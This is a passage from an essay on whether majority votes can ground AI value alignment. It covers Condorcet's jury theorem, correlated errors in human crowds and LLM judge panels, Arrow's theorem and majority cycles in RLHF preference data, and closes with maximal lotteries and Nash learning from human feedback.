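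Condorcet's theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter has the same chance of choosing it, that this chance is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If so, the chance that the majority of an odd number of voters is right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to about 0.75 for 11 voters and about 0.98 for 101. The votes are like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct side 60% of the time. After many tosses, the share of correct ones will be close to 60%, and so more than half.

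This is a strong argument for polling the public. An expert who is right 90% of the time does worse than the majority of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time. Even if people are right only 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time, and a majority of the 1.3 million Moral Machine users would almost never be wrong. If the assumptions held, a government that wanted the right answer would do better to run a large poll than to appoint an ethics commission, and it would not need to know which voters were wise.

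But by the same arithmetic, a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter if voters tend to be wrong. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, a majority is right with probability 0.352 with three voters, about 0.25 with 11 and about 0.02 with 101.

The votes alone do not show whether the voters are more likely to be right or wrong. If 70% of a large group choose the same option, and the other assumptions hold, each person had either about a 70% or about a 30% chance of being right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes a similar point about people who consult several AI systems. The chance of seeing a given split among the advisers is the same whether each is right with probability $p$ or $1 - p$. We therefore need other evidence that the voters are reliable to know whether the majority is.

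### Is there a correct answer?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), jury theorems need a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Such an answer can exist even if societies construct morality, as long as the construction came before the vote. Voters can then be right or wrong about what their society has constructed.

That helps with questions on which a society has a settled practice, such as whether a shopkeeper may lie about a product. It helps less with driverless cars, because human drivers rarely decide in advance whom to hit, so there may be no settled practice for respondents to be right about.

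The correct answer may also differ from person to person. In versions of the theorem for this case, each voter tries to identify what is right by their own standard, and the majority tends to choose what is right by most people's standards. But that option may be only slightly better by those standards and terrible by everyone else's, and a majority vote does not measure how much better or worse an option is.

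The entry suggests that in politics the bigger problem is often an ambiguous question. In a presidential election, some voters may be asking which candidate would best promote the public good, while others are asking which would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The same problem can arise in data for AI systems. If a developer asks which of two answers is "better", one annotator may choose the kinder answer and another the more accurate one. They are then answering different questions, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply to their votes.

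### Do people beat chance?

Even when the correct answers are in dispute, researchers can check whether people's moral judgements respond to factors those people consider irrelevant. If someone's verdict on a dilemma depends on which of two cases they read first, at least one of the possible verdicts is mistaken by their own standards. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such research, found many competing perspectives and no clear winner. Passing these tests would not be enough to show that someone's judgements are reliable, because a prejudice can also be consistent.

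*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* applies Condorcet's theorem to the Moral Machine and Delphi. It argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to judge complicated crash dilemmas reliably, so the Moral Machine should not be expected to outperform a typical person. This follows only if people do no better than chance on these dilemmas. If each person were right even 51% of the time, independently of the others, the majority view among more than a million people would be right far more often than a typical person. The paper says crowdsourcing could in principle work for easier questions.

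I think that division is roughly right. Most people are probably much better than chance at judging whether it is wrong to torture a cat, but in such cases the majority would be large and few people would need a theorem to accept its verdict. We have less reason to assume that people beat chance on the hard cases, where designers most want help.

Voters also differ in how reliable they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if votes are independent, the most accurate rule gives more weight to better judges and negative weight to anyone who is usually wrong. Simple majority rule is the most accurate when voters are equally competent and both options are equally likely to be correct before the vote. Otherwise, the most accurate rule may break anonymity, neutrality or both, so a defender of majority rule cannot always appeal to both theorems.

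The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are better judges than others, but denies that anyone can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt. He argues that people without a vote could therefore reasonably object to being ruled by the supposed experts. If he is right, designers should count votes equally even when accuracy is their aim. Estlund still considers Condorcet's theorem "too shaky a basis" for defending democracy.

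### Shared evidence

People who vote in secret and have never met can still make the same mistakes, because they may have read the same misleading report, grown up with the same assumptions or answered the same badly worded question. The Moral Machine's users mostly answered alone, but that does not make their errors independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires.

Suppose all voters rely on the same evidence, which is sound 80% of the time and misleading the other 20%. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. Overall, one voter is right 62% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3$). The table compares majorities of these voters with majorities of independent voters who are also right 62% of the time.

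| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A majority vote can be no more reliable than the voters' evidence. A large majority is almost always right when that evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Adding voters beyond the first hundred or so does not help, and when the evidence is misleading, a large majority does worse than a single voter, who would have a 30% chance of being right.

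Suppose a car must either stay on the road or hit a bystander, and that wrongly hitting the bystander would be nine times as bad as wrongly staying on the road. The car should then hit the bystander only if the odds that this is right are better than nine to one. If voters are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 1.5. If both options are equally likely to be right before the vote, a lead of six votes gives odds of about 11 to one. Among 100 voters, a result of 53–47 is therefore enough, so even mistakes this unequal do not justify a two-thirds rule. Shared evidence would change this calculation, because the voters' judgements would no longer be independent.

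With the shared evidence in the table, no vote is enough. Even if a million people all agreed, the odds that they are right could not exceed four to one, because there is a 20% chance that the evidence they share is misleading. In that case the designers need different evidence, because a stricter voting rule cannot raise that limit.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model. If voters' errors tend to occur together, even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes. The best voting threshold can change with these correlations, and it also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The researchers calibrated the model on votes from 28 language models across four tasks, and it predicted the losses on held-out questions.

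### How moral judgements influence each other

Experiments confirm that people's moral judgements are not independent once they learn what others think. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used 135 dilemmas about personal relationships, drawn from online discussions. Participants revised their judgements after seeing very little information about what others thought, and disagreement with the group was the strongest predictor of revision. According to the paper, a group's certainty may reflect insight or amplify a shared mistake. The experiment could not show which, because the dilemmas had no agreed answers.

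*Moral conformity in a digital world* describes a study in which participants judged dilemmas either privately or alongside people secretly working with the experimenters. Those who judged in a group moved towards its view of what was permissible. But in another study the effect was smaller for moral norms than for norms of decency and social convention, so people do not simply repeat whatever they hear.

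Discussion has a similar effect. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* found that people's private ratings of a dilemma were closer together after their group had discussed it. Five people who agree after a discussion therefore provide less evidence than five people who reached the same view separately. The discussion may still have moved the whole group closer to the truth, for example if one member pointed out a relevant fact that the others had missed.

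### A majority that reversed itself

History provides the best evidence that large majorities can share a moral error. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of American adults approved of marriages between Black and White people in 1958. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, 20% approved. Approval did not reach a majority until 1997, and in 2021 it was 94%.

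The overwhelming views of 1958 and 2021 cannot both be correct, unless the morality of these marriages changed in between. So most people were wrong in at least one of those years, whether or not present-day opinion is right. That would be practically impossible if each person had been more likely than not to be right and their errors had been independent.

One objection to this conclusion is that what is right in a society is whatever most of its members believe is right, so both majorities were right in their own time. But then a majority cannot be mistaken, and Condorcet's theorem has nothing to explain. A better objection is that "approve" is ambiguous. Some people who said they disapproved may have meant that the couple would suffer in a hostile society, not that the marriage was wrong. This probably explains some of the shift from 4% to 94% approval, but I doubt it explains most of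 it.

The errors also varied between social groups. In 1968, 56% of non-White adults approved of these marriages, compared with 17% of White adults. Under an anonymous rule, the larger group's disapproval decides the matter, even though laws against these marriages were part of a system that harmed the smaller group. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved, compared with 27% of those aged 50 or over. Approval that year was 60% in the West and 33% in the South, so a designer would have found a majority in favour by polling Westerners but not by polling Southerners, however many people they asked.

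Requiring a supermajority to ban interracial marriage would not have helped in 1958, when only 4% were in favour of it and opponents could have met almost any threshold. Requiring one to permit it would have delayed legalisation even longer than simple majority rule. A court legalised the marriages nationwide about thirty years before a majority approved of them, so following the majority would clearly have been the worse policy in this case. One case does not show that courts are generally better at morality than the public, and courts have made terrible decisions about race too.

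### Panels of language models

Some developers now ask several language models, instead of people, which of two answers is better, and take a vote. Many of the tests have answer keys, so researchers can measure how often the models make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. On average the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred together. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

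$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. The ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. The formula measures how much independent information the panel provides, and does not predict how often its majority will be right.

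More capable models still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on 91–93% of the questions in one test. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single model. On a set of questions about the safety of chatbot answers, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average individual model.

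*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even larger effect with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

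In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the correct one.

These findings count against treating agreement between models as strong evidence that a moral judgement is correct, but they are less informative about agreement between people. Kohli estimated that the human annotators on the main dataset were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the models. His answer key was also the majority view of 100 human annotators, so an error that most of them shared would have counted as a correct answer. This may not matter much for sentence pairs, but using the majority view as the answer key for moral questions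 would assume what the democracy argument has to establish.

### The replies of epistemic democrats

Epistemic democrats defend democracy at least partly because they think it tends to reach correct decisions. Many accept that the original assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem are unrealistic, but argue that more realistic ones still favour large groups. In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann reinterpret competence and independence so that the theorem applies more widely, then ask which political institutions would make best use of it.

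Spiekermann had already proved a revised theorem with Franz Dietrich. It allows voters to share evidence, which may mislead them on some questions. Voters need only tend to be competent, meaning that their chance of being right is, say, 70% at least as often as it is 30%, and likewise for every other pair of chances equally far above and below 50%. Their errors must also be independent once we account for shared influences. Under these assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a limit below 100%. For the voters in the table above, the majority is right at most 80% of the time, which is still better than a single voter's 62%.

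This is a good reply to someone who rejects majorities merely because they sometimes make terrible mistakes. The Gallup figures are compatible with it, since interracial marriage may have been a question on which shared influences misled people. According to the theorem, majorities do well on average over many questions. Designers cannot use it to identify the questions on which people are misled, and a car or chatbot that follows the majority on one of those will repeat the mistake wherever people use it.

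The political theorist Hélène Landemore puts more emphasis on diversity. Members of a large and inclusive group think about a problem in different ways, so they are less likely to overlook the same thing. Deliberation lets them combine what they know. It makes their judgements more alike, but it can also make each person more competent. The revised theorem permits deliberation because it does not require people's evidence to be separate.

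Large groups have some advantage over individuals on questions whose answers researchers can check. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. On average, the crowd's answer was more accurate than those of about 65% of the individuals. This advantage is much smaller than one would expect from Condorcet's original theorem, and the study does not show that crowds do as well on moral questions.

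These replies also depend on features that many polls for AI systems lack. The Moral Machine showed its users short descriptions of crashes and gave them no way to hear from each other. Most annotators who compare chatbot answers don't discuss the answers with each other either. Recruiting more people of the same kind to answer the same questions would do little to correct the errors they share. It would be better to recruit people with different experiences, including people the decision would harm, and to give them more information before they vote.

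The revised theorem supports asking a crowd rather than letting one engineer decide, if the engineer has the same evidence as everyone else and is no better at interpreting it. It gives less support to choosing a poll over a commission that spends months taking evidence from doctors, road-safety experts and disabled pedestrians. The commission might be smaller, but the same 80% limit would not apply to it if its evidence was better.

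## Three or more options: majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The theorems of May and Condorcet both concern two options. With three, majority rule may not pick a winner, even if every respondent has a clear and consistent view.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to allocate a scarce treatment, and several patients need the last dose. The developers ask three respondents to rank three policies: give the dose to the sickest patient, give it to the patient who would benefit most, or hold a lottery.

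| Respondent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sickest | Most benefit | Lottery |
| Ben | Most benefit | Lottery | Sickest |
| Cara | Lottery | Sickest | Most benefit |

Each ranking makes sense. Ana thinks need matters most and dislikes leaving the decision to chance. Ben wants the dose to do as much good as possible and would rather draw lots than pick the patient least likely to recover. Cara wants every patient to have the same chance and objects most to choosing by expected benefit, because that counts against people who are old or disabled.

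Ana and Cara prefer "sickest" to "most benefit". Ana and Ben prefer "most benefit" to the lottery. Ben and Cara prefer the lottery to "sickest". This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever policy the developers choose, two of the three respondents prefer the same alternative to it, so the rule "do what most people judge right" does not determine which policy to choose.

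### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

Committees often vote on two options at a time, putting the winner of each vote against the next option. Here are the three possible orders:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest v. most benefit | Sickest | Sickest v. lottery | Lottery |
| Most benefit v. lottery | Most benefit | Most benefit v. sickest | Sickest |
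| Lottery v. sickest | Lottery | Lottery v. most benefit | Most benefit |

The policy that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome, even though everyone votes honestly and the majority wins each vote.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that an agenda-setter can sometimes use a series of majority votes to move from any policy to any other. His theorem concerns policies that vary along two or more scales, where each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. It applies when no policy can win or tie against every other. This is usually the case, because such a policy exists only if the voters' ideals are arranged very symmetrically.

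Suppose the hospital's system gives patients up to 50 points for expected benefit, and the respondents must decide how many points to allow for urgency and for time spent waiting. Ana wants 50 for urgency and 40 for waiting, Ben wants 80 and 40, and Cara wants 50 and 70. They start from a compromise, and the agenda-setter makes four proposals in turn.

| Urgency | Waiting | Who prefers this to the previous policy |
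|---|---|---|
| 59 | 49 | (starting policy) |
| 70 | 60 | Ben and Cara |
| 69 | 21 | Ana and Ben |
| 98 | 50 | Ben and Cara |
| 3 | 49 | Ana and Cara |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, but the final policy gives urgency almost no weight. All three respondents wanted at least 50 points for urgency, and all three prefer the policy they started with to the final one.

To do this, the agenda-setter must know what the voters want and control every proposal, and the voters must not look ahead. Members of a legislature can usually resist by making their own proposals. A fifth vote, between the final policy and the original one, would unanimously restore the original. Respondents to a survey about an AI system can't call that vote, because the developers choose the options.

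### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings avoids these problems without giving up something else that seems reasonable.

Take a fixed list of at least three options and a finite group of $n$ people, with $n \geq 2$. Write $x \succ_i y$ if person $i$ ranks $x$ above $y$, and $x \succ y$ if the collective result does. The symbol $\succsim$ means "at least as high as". A profile $R = (R_1, \ldots, R_n)$ lists everyone's rankings, and a rule $f$ turns each profile into a collective result $f(R)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now standard form:

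- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have. $f(R)$ exists for every possible profile $R$.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. For all $x$ and $y$, $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$, and if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$, then $x \succsim z$.
- Weak Pareto: the rule respects unanimity. If $x \succ_i y$ for every $i$, then $x \succ y$.
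- Non-dictatorship: nobody always gets their way. There is no person $d$ such that, for every profile and every $x$ and $y$, $x \succ_d y$ implies $x \succ y$.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If everyone orders $x$ and $y$ the same way in $R$ as in $R^*$, then $f(R)$ and $f(R^*)$ also order them the same way.

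Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five.

One way to prove Arrow's theorem is to show that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. Call a group *decisive* if, for any options $x$ and $y$, the result ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone in the group does. By weak Pareto, the group of all respondents is decisive. We can then find smaller and smaller decisive groups until we reach one with a single member, who is a dictator.

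The proof first requires showing that a group that gets its way on one pair when everyone else disagrees gets its way on every pair. Suppose the group gets its way in ranking "sickest" above "most benefit". Suppose also that its members rank sickest first, most benefit second and the lottery third, while everyone else ranks most benefit above both other policies. The result puts sickest above most benefit because the group gets its way on that pair, and most benefit above the lottery because everyone agrees, so it must put sickest above the lottery. We assumed nothing about how outsiders compare sickest with the lottery, and independence means that only people's comparisons of those two policies affect how the result ranks them. So the group gets its way on this pair too, whatever the outsiders think. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

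Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose one part has Ana's ranking, the other has Cara's, and everyone outside the group has Ben's. The whole group ranks sickest above most benefit, so the result does too. If the result also ranks sickest above the lottery, it matches the preference of the people with Ana's ranking on a pair where everyone else disagrees, so they are decisive on their own. Otherwise, the result ranks the lottery at least level with sickest, and therefore above most benefit. Only the people with Cara's ranking prefer the lottery to most benefit, so they are decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, a dictator.

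### Every rule based on rankings has this problem

The last step of the proof uses the same rankings that produce the majority cycle. Majority rule has no dictator because it fails to produce a ranking in such cases, which violates the social ordering condition. It satisfies the other four conditions.

The Borda count always returns a ranking but breaks independence. In the earlier example, three people ranked the options A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so B beat A by 7 points to 6. If those two people move A above C, A beats B by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

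Plurality rule also breaks independence, so a critic who rejects majority rule because of Arrow's theorem must reject these alternatives too. An ethics commission that combines its members' rankings has the same problem. Engineers who poll nobody may have it too if they rank the three policies separately by need, benefit and equality and then try to combine the rankings, because the criteria take the place of voters. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for combining criteria doesn't have to handle every possible profile. If she is right, the theorem doesn't apply to the engineers, but they still need a way to combine the criteria.

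Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved a result in majority rule's favour. Roughly, if people's rankings are restricted enough for some rule to meet Arrow's remaining conditions while treating voters and options equally, majority rule meets them too.

The theorem does not show how often a rule goes wrong. A rule that produced a cycle for one profile in a billion would still violate the social ordering condition. Arrow said that most voting systems would not work badly all the time, and that he had proved only that all of them can work badly sometimes.

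Developers who need only one policy may wonder why the result has to be a complete ranking. Amartya Sen showed that a rule can meet the other conditions if collective ties need not be consistent, so that x may tie with y, and y with z, while x beats z. But Allan Gibbard proved that any such rule creates an oligarchy. If every oligarch prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y, and if even one does, the result cannot rank y above x. If the rule treats everyone equally, everyone is an oligarch. Any one of the Moral Machine's 1.3 million users could then block a collective preference, so nearly every pair of options would tie.

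Independence is the more tempting condition to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have said surprisingly little to justify it. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that it sounds plausible because the word "irrelevant" is ambiguous. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, were not obviously irrelevant, but the condition excludes them too.

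I think Mackie is right that such opinions can carry information. Ben puts the lottery between the other two policies, which might suggest that he sees a large difference between them. But this is weak evidence, because the number of options between two policies depends partly on who wrote the list. Giving up independence therefore lets the developers influence the result by adding options that nobody would choose.

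### When the options lie on a line

The economist Duncan Black found a common situation in which majority rule satisfies every condition except unrestricted domain. Suppose the respondents are deciding only whether to give 20, 50 or 80 points for urgency. Ana ranks the options 80, 50, 20, Ben ranks them 20, 50, 80, and Cara ranks them 50, 80, 20. Ben and Cara prefer 50 to 80, while Ana and Cara prefer both 50 and 80 to 20. The majority ranking is therefore 50, 80, 20, with no cycle.

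These preferences are *single-peaked*. The options lie on a line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Black proved in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority votes always produce a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many favourites on one side as on the other. (With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the ranking, but adding a fixed imaginary ballot solves this.)

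Morreau points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the original three rankings are not single-peaked along any line. If they were, the middle option would be nobody's last choice, because one of its neighbours would always be further from a person's favourite. But each of the three policies is somebody's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle.

Black's result helps with questions of degree, such as how cautious a chatbot should be when users ask about medicines. It doesn't help when people disagree about which consideration matters, as Ana, Ben and Cara do, and many moral disagreements are of that kind. The result doesn't extend even to two scales. In the example with points for urgency and waiting, each respondent has one ideal policy and likes others less the further they are from it, but the agenda-setter can still lead them to almost any policy.

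Separate votes on the two scales would prevent that. The respondents would settle on 50 points for urgency and 40 for waiting, the median on each scale. But somebody would still have to decide how to divide the question, and this division gives Ana exactly what she wants. Discussion may also help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's rankings closer to single-peaked.

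### Grades and comparable scores

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. Respondents could instead grade each policy, and the developers could choose the one with the highest median grade. These grades fit the rankings that produced the cycle:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cara | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Most benefit | Good | Good | Wrong | Good |
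| Lottery | Wrong | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

"Most benefit" now wins. Median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades, and in a 2012 interview Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover this way of voting.

However, this method does not always follow the majority. It chooses "most benefit" here, although most respondents (Ana and Cara) prefer "sickest". It also requires grades to mean much the same thing to everyone. If Ana calls a policy "wrong" and Ben calls it "acceptable", although they agree about its merits, the median reflects their different uses of the words. Morreau has proved that when people's grading standards can differ very widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a problem closely related to Arrow's arises.

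Sen found that it is not enough by itself to have people report numerical scores, so that the size of the difference between options matters. Say each respondent gives 10 points to their first choice, 5 to their second and none to their third, and each policy gets 15 points in total. If either Ana or Ben alone used a scale from 0 to 20 instead, that person's favourite would win. None of these sets of totals is the correct one unless ten of Ana's points mean the same as ten of Ben's.

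If scores are comparable between people, developers can use many rules, such as choosing the policy with the highest total. Giving everyone the same scale can make the scores look comparable, but this assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to each respondent. That might be fair, but it is a moral assumption that the respondents did not vote on.

### Does the majority have a will?

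The political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion from Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he took it as a mathematical proof that "populist democracy", in which government carries out the will of the people, is impossible. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that the result of a vote depends on the voting rule and the agenda as well as on what people want. He thought that because observers usually cannot tell how much each contributed, the result has no clear meaning as an expression of the popular will. He still supported elections because they let voters remove officials.

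Riker supported this view with historical cases, including the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal in Congress to ban slavery in any territory the United States acquired from Mexico. He reconstructed how members of the House of Representatives ranked the options and concluded that their majority preferences formed a cycle.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie re-examined Riker's cases and argued that almost none of the supposed cycles was real. The records show how legislators voted on some pairs of options but not how they ranked all of them, so historians must infer the rest. Mackie contends that Riker inferred the wrong rankings, and that more plausible ones remove the cycles.

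If Mackie is right, Riker lacks good examples of cycles that changed history. That doesn't refute Arrow's theorem or show that cycles cannot happen, but Riker's argument needed them to be a regular danger. His other point still holds, because voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings even when there is no cycle. In the example with five people, majority rule picks A and the Borda count picks B. But this doesn't make the group's will meaningless. All five rank B above C, and any sensible rule will respect that, so the rankings rule out C and leave open only whether A or B should win.

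Riker defends democracy more modestly, on the grounds that voters can remove a government whose decisions they dislike. Even this defence does little to support the democracy argument, because respondents who label answers for a chatbot have no similar power over its developers.

### How often cycles occur

Three people can each rank three options in six ways, which gives 216 combinations. A cycle occurs in the 12 combinations where they hold Ana's, Ben's and Cara's rankings in any order, or the reverse of all three. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%. It rises to about 8.8% with a very large number of voters. Adding options has a much bigger effect than adding voters. In simulations with 25 voters, 8.4% of those with three options had no option that beat all the others, compared with 47.5% of those with ten.

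These figures assume that people's rankings are random and have nothing in common, which is close to the worst case. If a population leans even slightly towards a consistent order, a large enough sample will usually reveal it. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues made this argument in *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006) and found little evidence of cycles in the survey and election data they examined.

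Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey covered 37 studies of 265 real elections, and 25 of the elections (9.4%) had a cycle. That rate is probably an overestimate, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. The rate was 0.7% in 883 three-candidate contests that researchers extracted from ballots collected by Britain's Electoral Reform Society.

Cycles are also less common when more people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. So developers who ask thousands of people to choose between a few policies will probably not encounter a cycle. I am less confident about policies that appeal to different moral principles, because they may not line up along a single scale, as political candidates often do from left to right.

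### Cycles in AI feedback

Chatbot developers face a harder case, because there are very many possible answers and often only a few annotators judge each one. Reward models also cannot represent a majority cycle, because they give each answer a single score.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three answers in a cycle, where two-thirds of annotators prefer each answer to the next. In the standard model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of people preferring one to the other, which here is $\log 2$. The three differences must add up to zero because the cycle ends where it began, but the preferences require them to add up to $3\log 2$. Conversely, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference.

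The same paper proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. The number of annotators can stay as low as three. With $n$ answers,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It is easy to see why if there are three annotators with random rankings. Divide 300 answers into 100 separate sets of three. Each set has a 5.6% chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that none does is $0.944^{100}$, or about 0.3%.

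The theorem assumes that each annotator independently ranks all the answers without ties. The rankings may be completely random, or they may follow the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. An annotator then chooses a first answer with probability proportional to its weight, chooses a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. An answer with a weight of 9 therefore has a 90% chance of being ranked above one with a weight of 1. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many answers there are, so even the worst answer keeps some chance of beating the best. This assumption is doubtful for chatbots, which can produce endless nonsense that nobody would prefer to a sensible reply.

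Developers who want only the best answer can ignore a cycle among mediocre ones, but under the same assumptions, the chance that some answer beats all the others also falls towards zero. With three annotators it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with many annotators almost in proportion to $1/n$. Even a strong favourite is likely to lose to some rivals when there are many of them. If it has a weight of 9 and its 100 rivals each have a weight of 1, each rival has a 2.8% chance of being preferred to it by at least two of three annotators, so the favourite loses to about three rivals on average.

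The cycles in these results come from using a few annotators to represent the population, so they are not evidence that the public's moral judgements are cyclical. In the Luce model, a majority of the whole population always prefers an answer with a higher weight to one with a lower weight, so the population has no cycle. If developers kept the list of answers fixed and recruited more annotators, the majorities would come to follow the order of the weights and the cycles would disappear.

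Existing preference data do not settle how common cycles are. The paper cites a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard for real-world cycles, but that study concerns Danish voters, not chatbot answers. Dong and colleagues used data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and found that people's preferences became harder to fit with one set of scores as the model distinguished more finely between items. But preferences can be hard to fit without being cyclical, like those of the five people in the earlier example.

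Labels can also form a cycle when the population's majority preferences do not. This sometimes happens in the same example if only one person labels each pair. To measure genuine majority cycles, researchers would have to ask many people about every pair in a set of answers, which is expensive.

### Choosing by lottery

A system could respond to a cycle by choosing at random. The mathematician Peter Fishburn analysed a method of this kind in 1984, called maximal lotteries. Let $m(x,y)$ be the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery that picks each option $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is maximal if

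$$\sum_x p(x)\,m(x,y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

In other words, no single option has a majority advantage over the lottery on average.

For Ana, Ben and Cara, the lottery gives each policy a probability of one third. Any fixed policy then ties with the lottery on average, because the lottery is as likely to pick the policy that the fixed policy beats as the one it loses to. If "sickest" had a higher probability than the others, the drawn-lots policy would beat the lottery on average, since it beats "sickest". Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often is best for the same reason.

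The probabilities change if the margins are unequal. Suppose that, in a larger group, "sickest" beats "most benefit" by 20 percentage points, "most benefit" beats the drawn-lots policy by 40, and the drawn-lots policy beats "sickest" by 20. The maximal lottery picks "sickest" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In a three-way cycle, an option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

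A proposed training method already uses this idea. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, two language models compete to give the answer that people would prefer. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the solution of this game matches a maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalise the models for moving too far from their original behaviour, so the match is not exact.

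*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* presents this randomness as a way of preserving minority preferences, but I think that claim is too strong. If one answer beats every other, even by 51% to 49%, the method gives it all the probability, and the answers the 49% preferred get none. A minority benefits only if no answer beats all the others. Even then, an answer in the cycle can be left out, as in the paper's example with four answers, where three have a probability of one third each and the fourth has none.

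Still, a lottery is a fair way to choose between options with equal claims. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cara, no rule that treats respondents and policies equally could justify picking any one policy. The hospital could draw once and apply the chosen policy to everybody. If it drew a new policy for each dose, similar patients would face different rules. A chatbot that randomised in this way could tell one user that an act is wrong and another that it is permissible.

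### Training a model to respect majorities

When majorities do form a consistent ranking, developers may want the reward model to reproduce it. Hollender and Kraiczy call this property pairwise majority consistency. The standard training method does not guarantee it, partly because RLHF resembles a Borda count. They ask whether more flexible reward models or better data could solve the problem. They also study a weaker requirement, that the model respect any comparison on which everyone agrees.

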